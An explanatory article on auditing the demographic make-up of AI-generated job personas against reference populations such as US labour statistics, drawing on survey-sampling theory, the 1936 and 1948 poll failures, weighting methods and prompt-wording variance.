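# Choosing the population that AI-generated personas are compared with, and when US labour statistics are a biased reference

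## What a persona audit counts and what it compares

A persona audit studies the fictional people that a language model describes when asked for, say, a nurse or an electrician. Each short description, called a persona, usually includes a name, gender, ethnicity and job. Auditors collect many personas, count how many are women, Black or Hispanic, and compare the resulting shares with those in a real group of people, called the reference population. For jobs in the United States, the reference population is usually the workforce as described in a yearly table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which is based on a monthly household survey.

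A persona audit compares a number from the model with one from a reference population. The second number depends on which population the auditor chose and how well it was measured, so a poor choice or a poor measurement can also make the audit wrong.

This example uses pharmacists, and all its figures are invented. The auditor first writes a prompt, the instruction that goes to the model. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a real audit of 41 occupations, used the words "Generate a profile for:", then the job title, then "in the United States". It required seven fields in each reply (name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography) and gave no instruction about balance between groups. For pharmacists, the model might return a profile of a 38-year-old woman, with a salary and a few lines on why she likes the work.

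One such reply tells the auditor almost nothing, because the same prompt may yield a man the next time. So the auditor sends it again, say 1,000 times, and starts a fresh conversation for each request. Within a single long conversation the model could adjust later personas to balance earlier ones, which is why van der Linden and colleagues kept their requests separate. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 invented pharmacists are women, while the official table puts women at 60% of real ones. The gap is the share among the personas minus the share in the reference:

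gap = 80% − 60% = +20 percentage points

A positive gap means that the personas include a larger share of a group than the reference does, and a negative gap means a smaller share. With only two genders in the count, the gap for men is −20. If the auditor ran all 1,000 requests again, the 80% would probably change by no more than two or three points by chance. With 10,000 requests, the change would probably be less than one point, but the larger sample would not correct an error in the official 60%.

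The auditor then repeats the exercise for other occupations, because a gap for pharmacists might be peculiar to that occupation. One such audit, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), compares personas with BLS figures for 2025. The base model it tested (a model not yet trained to be an assistant) produced a higher share of women than BLS reports in nearly all of 84 occupations.

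Long before language models could write personas, product teams planned around the needs of fictitious users who each stood for a segment of real users. In *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 articles on creating personas with AI and found no evaluation of any kind in 45% of them. In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) examined 83 prompts from the research literature and found that nearly all the resulting personas had demographic attributes, and that their uses extended to counsellor training and storytelling. Market researchers also survey invented shoppers, and *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test of this method against 9,300 human respondents in 57 surveys about personal-care products. Other researchers generate people to fill datasets for training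 or testing models. If the mix of personas is wrong, a design team may plan for the wrong users. Van der Linden and colleagues cite earlier research finding that readers who never meet anyone like themselves in a profession may be less likely to think it open to them. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, so a survey panel with the wrong mix of groups would distort the total more than the same mix of real people would.

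### Four meanings of "representative"

"The personas are not representative" is a much less clear statement than "there is a gap", though it is easy to move from the second to the first. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the word "representative" in 1979 and 1980, collecting its uses in newspapers, science and statistics. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, reports that they found nine types of meaning, three of which were variants of another, and more confusion among statisticians than among journalists. In one type, a writer praises data as representative without offering evidence. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word from nineteenth-century statistics to present-day AI research. They call it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term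 for a word into which people pack several meanings. Four of the meanings matter for personas.

A representative case may be a typical one, the average or characteristic member of a group, but somebody has to decide what counts as normal. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 book about Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. But they wrote that Muncie's largely white and native-born population was unusual for an industrial city, and they left its Black residents out of their results. Newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the whole country.

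"Representative" can also mean a proportionate miniature, in which every group has the same share as in the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare this to a model train set. Persona audits rely on this meaning, since a miniature would show a gap of zero for every group. But a set of personas can be a miniature only with respect to the attributes that somebody counted. A set can have the right share of women even if every woman in it is under thirty. Matching on every attribute at once soon becomes impractical. Ochsner repeats an old calculation in which eight ordinary characteristics, including sex, marital status, region and income, with two to six categories each, produce 57,600 combinations to fill.

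Survey statisticians often use "representative" to describe how a researcher picked the sample, regardless of who ended up in it. Chasalow and Levy credit this usage to Jerzy Neyman, who argued in 1934 that one could define a representative method even where one could not define a representative sample. On this view, a sample with far too many pharmacists from small towns may still be usable, provided that the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. Kruskal and Mosteller accepted the word only for probability sampling, and then only from writers who went on to describe their procedure.

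The last meaning is coverage, which means that every relevant group is present, in whatever proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to Noah's Ark. Some AI researchers go further and ask for equal numbers from each group, so that a system gets enough examples of small groups to work well for them. Coverage is a more familiar idea in machine learning than the miniature. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a large machine learning conference in 2021 and found that 66 relied on coverage and 15 on the miniature, with some papers using more than one notion. Readers from machine learning and survey research could therefore understand "representative personas" differently.

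The verdict on the 1,000 invented pharmacists depends on the standard used. They fail as a miniature, because their gender split differs from the table's by 20 points. They pass as coverage of the two genders, since 200 of them are men. They also pass as typical, at least loosely, because the most common persona is a woman and so is the most common pharmacist in the table. They can't be judged as the product of sound selection, because nobody drew them from a list of pharmacists and no real pharmacist had any chance of being included.

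Suppose that the auditor now tells the model to produce 500 women and 500 men. The gap for women falls to −10, so the set is a better miniature than before, though still a poor one. Its coverage is now perfect by one measure that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose, the Shannon entropy of the group shares. To compute it, one multiplies each group's share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

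entropy = −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ

For two groups, the figure runs from 0 if everyone belongs to one group to 1 if the groups are equal. The original personas, at 80 to 20, score 0.72, and the even split scores 1. A set that copied the official table exactly, at 60 to 40, would score 0.97. By this measure, an exact copy of the workforce has slightly worse coverage than the even split, which misstates the share of women by ten points. Which of the two a user should prefer depends on what the personas are for.

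Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". Anyone who calls personas representative needs to state at least the population, the attributes compared, and which of these meanings they intend.

### Three senses of a biased reference

"Biased" is similarly ambiguous when critics apply it to the reference. Someone who objects to using official labour statistics as the reference may have any of three complaints, which call for different responses.

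The figure may be wrong even if it describes the right people in suitable categories, because the survey behind it missed some of them or recorded them incorrectly. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, describe a 1998 Dutch survey for which they could check in official registers whether each person in the sample received a social allowance, including those who never responded. The share was 12.1% in the full sample and 10.5% among those who had responded after one month. A second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%, but the share among respondents moved slightly further from the true figure, to 10.4%. An error like this also changes the gap. If women were really 63% of pharmacists and not 60%, the gap in the example would be 17 points instead of 20.

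A reference figure can also be accurate for the people it covers but describe the wrong population for the comparison. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that data representative of Boston may not be representative of Indianapolis, or of Boston thirty years later. The choice of population can greatly change the result of a persona audit. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) uses worldwide employment estimates from the International Labour Organization as its reference. Professionals make up 10.4% of the world's workers, but between 26.6% and 62.2% of the personas, depending on the model. The gap would be smaller if the same personas were compared with the workforce of a rich country, where professional jobs are more common. The reference's categories also limit what can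 be compared. The BLS table has only men and women, so van der Linden and colleagues had to restrict their comparison to those two groups, and there is no official share to compare with the share of nonbinary personas.

The remaining complaint is about the world that the figure describes, and it applies even when the figure is right and the population well chosen. Suresh and Guttag call this problem historical bias, and note that it persists even with perfect sampling and measurement. In 2018, women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, and Google had by then changed its image search results for "CEO" to show more women. People could accept the 5% and still disagree about whether the search results should match it. In their own audit, van der Linden and colleagues treat the BLS shares as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal.

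Measurement error in the reference statistics requires a correction, or at least a margin of uncertainty around the gap. If the statistics cover different people or use different categories from the personas, the audit needs another table. But if the objection is that the statistics reflect an unequal world, a better table will not help, because the dispute is about what the personas should look like. Personas that matched the statistics exactly would reproduce the pattern the critic objects to.

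People mixed these complaints, and occasionally kept them apart, long before AI-generated personas existed. Chasalow and Levy, drawing on the historian Dan Bouk, recount that in the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white ones for two-thirds of the benefit. The companies cited mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Activists who campaigned for laws against the practice made two arguments, neither of which depended on the census having miscounted anyone. They said that figures shaped by slavery could not represent the future of a free population, a complaint that the figures described the wrong people. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal terms, whatever the mortality rates.

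## Survey theory: what makes a sample representative

Survey statisticians have argued since the 1890s about when part of a population can describe the whole. Persona auditors borrow their vocabulary, and the BLS table comes from a survey that uses their methods. Survey theory also shows that counting groups is not enough to check a sample, because the sample can match the population on every trait counted and still be badly wrong about the rest.

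### From miniature to method

Anders Nicolai Kiær, the first director of Norway's statistical office, argued for partial surveys at a meeting of the International Statistical Institute in Berne in 1895. Several prominent statisticians at the meeting thought only a complete count was acceptable, and one objected that nobody should calculate what they could observe. Two years later, Kiær set out his case in *The Representative Method of Statistical Surveys*, using results from two Norwegian surveys. He wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, and he thought the selection method mattered far more than the sample's size.

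For a study of incomes, Kiær's staff took 1891 census forms from selected districts and kept those of men of certain ages (17, 22, 27 and so on) whose surnames began with certain letters. For a parliamentary commission on pensions, officials spread about 80,000 interviews across the country to match its mix of industries. They told enumerators to visit rich and poor households as well as typical middle-class ones.

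Kiær then checked both samples against the census. Among men in towns, the commission's sample had 52.5% workers, compared with 51.5% in the census, and 10.6% clerical workers, compared with 10.7%. But 60% of the sampled men were married, compared with 53.3% in the census. Kiær suspected that enumerators had often failed to find young single men at home. The commission's secretary suspected an adjustment that staff had made to match the census on occupation, because it mainly affected unmarried men. A recount of the original returns gave much the same result.

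Kiær did not think the discrepancy was serious. He compared the sample and the population to a small and a large barrel with mixed contents. If probes in every direction found the same mixture in both, he argued, one could study the small barrel closely and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy call such a match on every variable at once the "universal representativeness ideal". They consider it impossible, partly because nobody can check every variable.

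By 1926 the Institute had accepted sampling and endorsed two methods. In random selection, chance decides who enters the sample. In purposive selection, the researcher picks groups of people, such as whole districts, whose averages on some known traits match those of the population. Statisticians called these traits controls.

The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani tried purposive selection on the 1921 census. The authorities were about to destroy the original forms, and Gini and Galvani wanted to keep a sample for future research. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, called controls, nearly matched those of the whole country. The averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly with the national ones, and the spread of values agreed even less well, including for the controls. Gini and Galvani ended up doubting that anyone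 could give a precise meaning to "a generally representative sample".

Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) proposed defining a representative method instead of a representative sample. A method is representative if the researcher can use any sample it produces to calculate an interval that will contain the true figure at a chosen rate, such as 95 times in 100, whatever the population is like. Neyman named these confidence intervals. If a simple random sample of 1,000 pharmacists were 60% women, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 63%.

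Purposive selection does not meet this standard. The Italians' estimates depended on a straight-line relation between the controls and the traits being estimated, which only an extensive enquiry could have confirmed. Neyman plotted average income against one of these controls, the birth rate, and the line was far from straight. He accepted that purposive selection could sometimes give perfect results, but credited them to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

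Under Neyman's definition, a representative method can still produce a bad sample. He had advised a Polish institute to use random selection for a survey of workers. He wrote that this advice would have been right even if the draw had gone badly, because he could calculate in advance how large an error to expect. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who remarked in 1939 that this is little comfort to the "victim of a poor draw".

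### Inclusion probabilities and weights

Early advocates of random sampling usually wanted everyone to have the same chance of selection. Later theory requires only that the researcher knows each person's chance, called the inclusion probability, and that it is above zero for everybody. A sample that meets both conditions is a probability sample. To estimate a total for the population, the researcher divides each sampled person's value by that person's inclusion probability and adds up the results:

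estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is the value for person i, πᵢ is that person's inclusion probability, and the sum runs over the people in the sample. Dividing the total by the population size gives the estimated average. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952.

Suppose that a region has 1,000 pharmacists, 800 in shops and 200 in hospitals, and that a researcher draws 40 at random from each group. A shop pharmacist has a 1 in 20 chance of selection and a hospital pharmacist has a 1 in 5 chance. The sample includes 26 women from shops and 16 from hospitals. That is 42 women out of 80, or 52.5%. But each shop pharmacist in the sample stands for 20 people and each hospital pharmacist for 5, so the estimate is

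26 × 20 + 16 × 5 = 600 women, or 60% of the 1,000

Half of this sample works in hospitals, compared with a fifth of the region's pharmacists. The sample can still produce a good estimate if each person is weighted by their chance of selection. A pharmacist with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 people when she is selected, so she counts as exactly one person on average across all the samples the researcher might have drawn. Weighting cannot correct for people who had no chance of selection, because they never appear in any sample.

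The researcher in this example used stratified sampling, dividing the population into groups (strata) and drawing a random sample from each. This prevents chance from over- or under-representing any group, and it helps most when the groups differ sharply. For example, a profession might have two equally large branches, one 90% women and the other 10%. In a simple random sample of 100 people, the estimated share of women has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 5 percentage points. Drawing 50 people from each branch reduces it to 3 points.

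Neyman also worked out how to divide a sample among the strata. Estimates are most precise when the number drawn from each stratum is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, so larger and more varied strata supply more of the sample. The best sample for a given budget may therefore be deliberately out of proportion to the population. But a division that suits one trait may be bad for another, so Neyman recommended sampling in proportion to stratum size when a survey has many purposes.

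### Quotas and the polls of 1936 and 1948

A quota sample can have the same group sizes as a stratified one, but interviewers choose the people within each group. Suppose an interviewer must find 60 women and 40 men who work as pharmacists. She visits city-centre shops on weekday mornings until she has filled both quotas. Her gender split is exact, but hospital pharmacists and people who work only at weekends had little or no chance of meeting her. Since nobody knows those chances, nobody can calculate weights to correct for them.

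Quota polling became well known after the US presidential election of 1936, when it competed with a much larger poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*. The magazine mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people on telephone and car registration lists, and got back nearly 2.4 million. It forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%, but Roosevelt won with 61%. George Gallup, Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper, who all used quotas, predicted the result more accurately. Gallup later blamed the magazine's failure on its mailing list, which he said had left out the poor.

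The mailing list was probably a smaller source of error than nonresponse. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalysed a 1937 Gallup poll that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. He estimated that, among people on the list who supported one of the two main candidates, 56.6% supported Roosevelt, so the poll would have predicted the right winner if everyone had replied. Instead, the magazine underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-candidate vote by 19.6 points. Lusinchi attributes 5.9 of those points to the list and 13.7 to differences between people who replied and people who did not.

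That division is uncertain. In the 1937 poll, 64% of people who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, although the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi had to adjust for this, and he could not directly check the preferences of those who did not reply. In 1988 the political scientist Peverill Squire used the same poll without such adjustments and attributed 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to non-response. He also found that Roosevelt would have won if everybody had replied.

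Gallup's own poll also over-represented people with telephones, a fault its quotas did not prevent. His organisation set quotas for state, urban or rural residence, gender, age, income and party preference, but left interviewers largely free to decide how to fill them. In the 1937 sample, 51.7% of people had a telephone, compared with 33.1% of the general population. Part of the difference may have been intentional, since Gallup was trying to match the electorate and deliberately interviewed fewer poor people.

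All three pollsters used quotas again in 1948, when Harry Truman ran against Thomas Dewey. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, a page on a statistics teaching site, lists forecasts that had Dewey ahead by 5 points (Crossley), 6 (Gallup) and 15 (Roper). Truman won by 5 points. According to the same page, each interviewer had to find a fixed number of people in categories that included sex, age, race and economic status, so the samples should have matched the electorate in these respects.

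Quotas may not have been the only cause of the failure. Time's *Situation Wanted*, published soon after the election, reported Gallup's explanation that Truman had won back supporters of a third candidate, Henry Wallace, and picked up undecided voters. Roper had been so confident that he announced on September 9 that he would publish no more figures unless something significant changed. A random sample taken that early could also have missed a late swing, but it would have let the pollsters calculate how much of the error to attribute to chance.

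### Reweighting a sample after collection

Many samples come out lopsided even when nobody used quotas, because some groups reply more often than others. If the researcher knows how large each group is in the population, post-stratification can correct the group sizes afterwards. The researcher sorts respondents into cells, such as women under 45, takes the average in each cell, and combines these averages using the population shares:

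post-stratified estimate = Σ (Nₕ/N) × ȳₕ

Nₕ/N is the share of the population in cell h, and ȳₕ is the average response in that cell. Summing (Nₕ/N)ȳₕ over all cells gives the same estimate as averaging all the responses after weighting each one by its cell's share of the population divided by the cell's share of the sample.

Suppose 200 pharmacists answer a survey about working hours, and the researcher knows the profession's true mix of gender and age. The figures are invented.

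| Cell | Share of population | Respondents | Weight | Work part-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 35% | 40 | 1.75 | 50% |
| Women 45 and over | 25% | 60 | 0.83 | 30% |
| Men under 45 | 15% | 20 | 1.50 | 20% |
| Men 45 and over | 25% | 80 | 0.63 | 10% |

Of the 200 respondents, 50 work part-time, which is 25%. But too few young women replied, and they work part-time most often. The post-stratified estimate is

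0.35 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 30.5%

Often the researcher knows only the separate totals, called margins. In this example, 60% of pharmacists are women and 50% are under 45. Raking adjusts the sample to one margin at a time. Half the respondents are women, so the researcher first multiplies the women's weights by 1.2 and the men's by 0.8. The weighted sample now has the right share of women, but only 32% of it is under 45. Correcting the age shares makes the gender shares slightly wrong again, so the researcher repeats the two adjustments until the sample matches both margins.

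The result depends on how gender and age went together among the people who replied. In the original sample, the ratio of younger to older people was 2.67 times as high among women as among men. Raking leaves that figure unchanged. In the population it is 2.33, so the raked cells come out close to the true ones but not equal to them. Many other combinations fit the same margins:

| | Women under 45 | Women 45 and over | Men under 45 | Men 45 and over |
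|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 35% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Raked sample | 35.8% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 25.8% |
| Same margins, few young women | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Same margins, many young women | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |

Every row has 60% women and 50% people under 45, so the share of young women can be anything from 10% to 50%. If the part-time rate in each cell stays fixed, the overall share of part-time workers ranges from 28% to 32%. The possible error is larger for a figure about the combination itself, such as the number of young women, which the margins barely restrict.

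Lusinchi used raking to estimate how car and telephone owners had voted in 1936. He knew the election result and roughly how many Americans owned each item, but had no count of votes by ownership. Among people who owned both, Roosevelt led by 10 points in the unweighted 1937 poll, but Landon led by 6 after raking. Roosevelt still had 53.9% support among people who owned at least one. The calculation assumes that ownership was as common among voters as among the general population.

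Reweighting can remove bias only if every cell that exists in the population has at least one respondent, and in practice several. If no man under 45 had replied to the pharmacists' survey, the researcher would have had nobody to weight up. The researcher could have merged young men with older men, but that would have assumed that both groups work similar hours. Adding variables soon creates empty cells, because the number of combinations multiplies, as in Ochsner's example.

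The population shares must also be correct. Suppose that young women are 30% of pharmacists and older men 30%, but an outdated register lists them as 35% and 25%. The true part-time share is then 28.5%, but post-stratification to the register gives 30.5%. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the BLS table, also depends on correct population figures, because its weights have to add up to outside estimates of the population.

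The hardest condition to meet is that, within each cell, the people who replied must resemble those who did not. The bias that remains after post-stratification is

Σ (Nₕ/N) × (average among respondents in cell h − average among everyone in cell h)

Unless errors in different cells happen to cancel, this is zero only if respondents are typical of their own cell. The *Digest* poll violated this condition in one group after another. Lusinchi estimates that 37.4% of the skilled workers who supported Landon returned their ballots, compared with 20.8% of those who supported Roosevelt. If skilled workers on the list had been evenly divided, Landon would have received 64% of their returned ballots. Weighting skilled workers to their correct share of the total would not have changed that 64%. The magazine had also collected data on how people voted in 1932, which was a more useful variable than occupation.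 Weighting by that vote would have given Roosevelt a majority of the electoral votes, though the estimates would still have been biased.

### How millions of answers can be worth a few hundred

The *Digest* editors trusted their poll partly because it was so large. A formula published in 2018 shows how little size can help. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that for any sample, random or not,

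sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The fraction of the population in the sample is f. The standard deviation of the trait, σ, measures how much people differ. Meng calls the remaining term, ρ, the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the trait and a variable that is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. If people with the trait are more likely to be in the sample, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

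The formula follows from the fact that the difference between the two averages equals the covariance between the trait and the 1s and 0s, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives the middle term. For example, if six of ten pharmacists are women and a sample of five includes four women, the sample overstates the share of women by 20 points. Here f is 0.5, so the middle term is 1. With σ at 0.49 and ρ at 0.41, the product is 0.41 × 1 × 0.49 = 0.20. The formula holds however the five were chosen, but it requires accurate answers because it covers only errors in who is in the sample.

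To find out what a non-random sample is worth, one can ask how large a simple random sample would have to be to have a typical error of the same size. That typical error is about σ/√m for a random sample of m people. Setting it equal to the error in Meng's formula gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. From a large online survey that he could compare with the election results, he estimated ρ for supporting Donald Trump at about −0.005. That gives

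m = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.005²) ≈ 404

The 2.3 million answers estimate Trump's support about as accurately as 400 random ones would. A correlation as small as −0.005 results if about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else does. If the electorate is evenly split, Trump then gets 47.5% in the sample instead of 50%. An analyst who treated the sample as random would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point around this wrong figure. Meng warns that larger datasets make analysts more confident in such wrong estimates.

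The same calculation gives an even worse result for the *Literary Digest* poll. The magazine received about one ballot for every 20 people who voted, and its estimate of Roosevelt's two-party share was 19.6 points too low. A simple random sample of about six people would have a typical error that large.

Random selection avoids this by keeping ρ tiny. In a simple random sample, its typical size is about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population, or 0.00007 for American voters. That is roughly 75 times smaller than Meng's estimate for Trump supporters. It is just as small for every other trait, including those the researcher never thought of. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. If ρ stays the same, the error for a given f does too, however many people that fraction contains. If ρ were 0.05, a sample of half of all eligible voters, some 115 million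 people, would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Non-random data can still be the better choice. Meng compares a random sample of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records that cover 80%. The records give the smaller error unless their ρ is more than about 26 times that of the survey. The survey's own ρ may be well above the level expected from random selection, because 40% of those selected did not respond. If the records covered only half the population, the limit would fall to about 13 times. Weighting can also help a non-random sample, but only if it reduces ρ enough to outweigh the extra variation from unequal weights. Meng thinks weighting is unlikely to bring ρ down to the level that random selection achieves.

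### Traits that nobody matched

Because Meng's formula is pure algebra, it applies within each demographic group as well as to the whole population. Quotas and post-stratification correct the sizes of the groups but not the errors within them. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) adds to Meng's election example the assumption that the 2.3 million respondents match the voting population on all demographics. Even then, the sample can be just as bad if Trump supporters in each group are slightly less willing to answer.

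Matching a sample to the population on one trait makes it match on another only to the extent that the two are related. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which a researcher wants the average length of people's right arms and selects people whose left arms are of average length. This works well because the two lengths are almost the same. Gender and age seldom predict other traits this well. If they account for 10% of the variance in some trait, the standard deviation within gender and age groups is still about 95% of the overall one. Matching on gender and age then reduces the error by only about 5%, provided that replying is as strongly related to the trait within those groups as it is overall.

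Tests on modern online samples show the same pattern. In research summarised by the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), adding quotas for ethnicity and education did not bring the results closer to the benchmarks. Weighting by demographics did not generally reduce bias in samples already selected by demographics. Some methods that used other kinds of variables looked more promising, perhaps because those variables were more closely related to the survey questions.

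A match is also better evidence that interviewers chose people well if nobody arranged it. If a researcher imposes the match through quotas or weights, it will appear however badly the interviewers chose, so it is no evidence about their choices. Kiær's staff picked his income sample by age and surname, and about 54% of the men in towns were married, close to the census figure of 53.3%. Officials fitted the commission's sample to the census by occupation, and the figure was 60%. The comparison favours the income sample, though, because its data came from the census forms and no enumerator had to find anyone at home.

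Even if a sample matches the population on several traits without being made to, that is only indirect evidence that it matches on another. Margaret Hogg, an early supporter of random sampling whom Chasalow and Levy quote, thought that only a random sample justified drawing conclusions about untestable traits from tested ones. A clear mismatch is easier to interpret. If a sample differs from an official figure by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the selection, the answers or the figure itself.

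## Why generated personas are not a sample of workers

Each of the 1,000 invented pharmacists has an age, a gender and a job, like a survey respondent, so the auditor can calculate a margin of error for the share of women. That margin indicates how far the share might be from the one across all the replies that one model would give to the same prompt. It doesn't indicate how far the share might be from the one among real pharmacists.

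### What repeated prompting samples

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Every complete reply therefore has some probability, and together these probabilities make up the output distribution. In the notation of *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, slightly simplified,

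r ∼ P(· | m, p, τ)

The reply r is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the model version m, the prompt p and the temperature τ. Van der Linden and colleagues note that some of the model versions they audited have since been retired, so nobody can draw from those distributions again.

Temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours tokens with high scores. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/τ). If there are only two candidates, such as "female" and "male" in the gender field, changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. Suppose that the invented pharmacists came from a temperature of 1, where 80% were women, and that the official share is still 60%:

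| Temperature | Odds of a woman | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | +40 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | +34 |
| 1.0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | +20 |
| 2.0 | 2 to 1 | 67% | +7 |

In practice a persona's gender may follow from a name or phrase earlier in the reply, so the effect is harder to predict than this.

The draws also need to be independent, so each request gets its own context window (the text a model can use while writing). *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), a study of stories about 106 occupations, used 75 separate sessions per occupation for each of its ten models.

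Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, compared separate requests with a single long reply. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 standard probability distributions, and tested whether the numbers fitted. When a model wrote all the numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was 7% of the distributions and the highest was 40%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed none. A model can partly compensate for earlier numbers in the same reply, but not for those from separate requests. Separate requests therefore show an auditor the output distribution without this compensation, though they are a worse way to obtain a balanced set.

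### Why a gap is not a sampling bias

Survey researchers can correct for unequal chances of selection if they know each person's inclusion probability. A persona has no inclusion probability because it is generated rather than selected from a population. Meng's formula does not apply either, because its data defect correlation cannot be computed when the sample contains no workers.

A gap of +20 points is a difference between two distributions, the model's output and the make-up of the workforce. It does not mean that the model reached too many female pharmacists and missed male ones. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about random numbers. The expected distance from the target after N separate requests is a fixed mismatch plus a noise term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so more requests reduce the noise but not the mismatch. A survey that reached every pharmacist and got accurate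 answers would have no error, but a model can produce a million personas and still have the same gap.

Real pharmacists influence the output because some text about them ends up in training data. But a famous pharmacist may appear in that data thousands of times and most others never, fictional pharmacists appear too, and later training changes the output again. Nobody can therefore calculate each worker's chance of selection. The usual survey remedies, such as revisiting people who were out, have no equivalent for generated personas. Researchers can change the gap between the personas and the workforce only by changing the prompt, the settings or the model.

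### What the standard error leaves out

For n independent personas of whom a share p are women, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 80% women, this gives

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.4 percentage points

The 95% intervals are therefore about 77.5% to 82.5% for 1,000 personas and 79.2% to 80.8% for 10,000.

The formula works well for repeats of the same exercise. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked it to describe a person who fitted each one, repeating the whole exercise ten times. On average 25.7% of the personas were women, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 points, where the formula gives 1.5. They then changed the answers in each questionnaire to maximise psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with coldness and nonconformity,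 and the share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89%. The close agreement between the ten runs did not show what a different prompt would produce.

That prompt had different content, but rewording the same request can also change the result. Suppose half of the many reasonable ways to ask for a pharmacist yield 80% women and the other half yield 50%, for an average of 65%. If the reference share is 60%, an auditor who happens to use a wording from the first half reports a gap of +20 points, although the average gap across wordings is +5. Generating another 9,000 personas from the same prompt would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

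Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview many people in a few villages. Neighbours tend to be alike, so an extra interview in the same village adds less information than one in a new village. Here the wordings take the place of villages. If the auditor picks k wordings at random and generates m personas with each, the variance of the overall share is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

The variance between wordings, σ_b², is 0.15² = 0.0225. The average variance within a wording, σ_w², is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.205. They add up to 0.2275, which is the variance of a single persona from a randomly chosen wording. If every persona came from its own randomly chosen wording, the variance for n personas would be 0.2275/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

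n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) = 0.0225/0.2275 ≈ 0.099

| Wordings | Personas per wording | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 points | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 15.0 points | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 points | 93 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.6 points | 347 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points | 1,000 |

If the auditor uses only one wording, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, or about 10, however many personas they generate. The auditor would not notice this in the data, which contain no variation between wordings. Adding occupations helps only if the wording's effect differs between occupations. If a phrase makes women more common in every occupation, the average over 41 occupations is off by about as much as the figure for pharmacists alone. Van der Linden and colleagues used one fixed prompt to keep their models comparable, and they acknowledge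 that their four models may have given similar results partly because they are sensitive to that prompt in the same way.

### Experiments on wording and temperature

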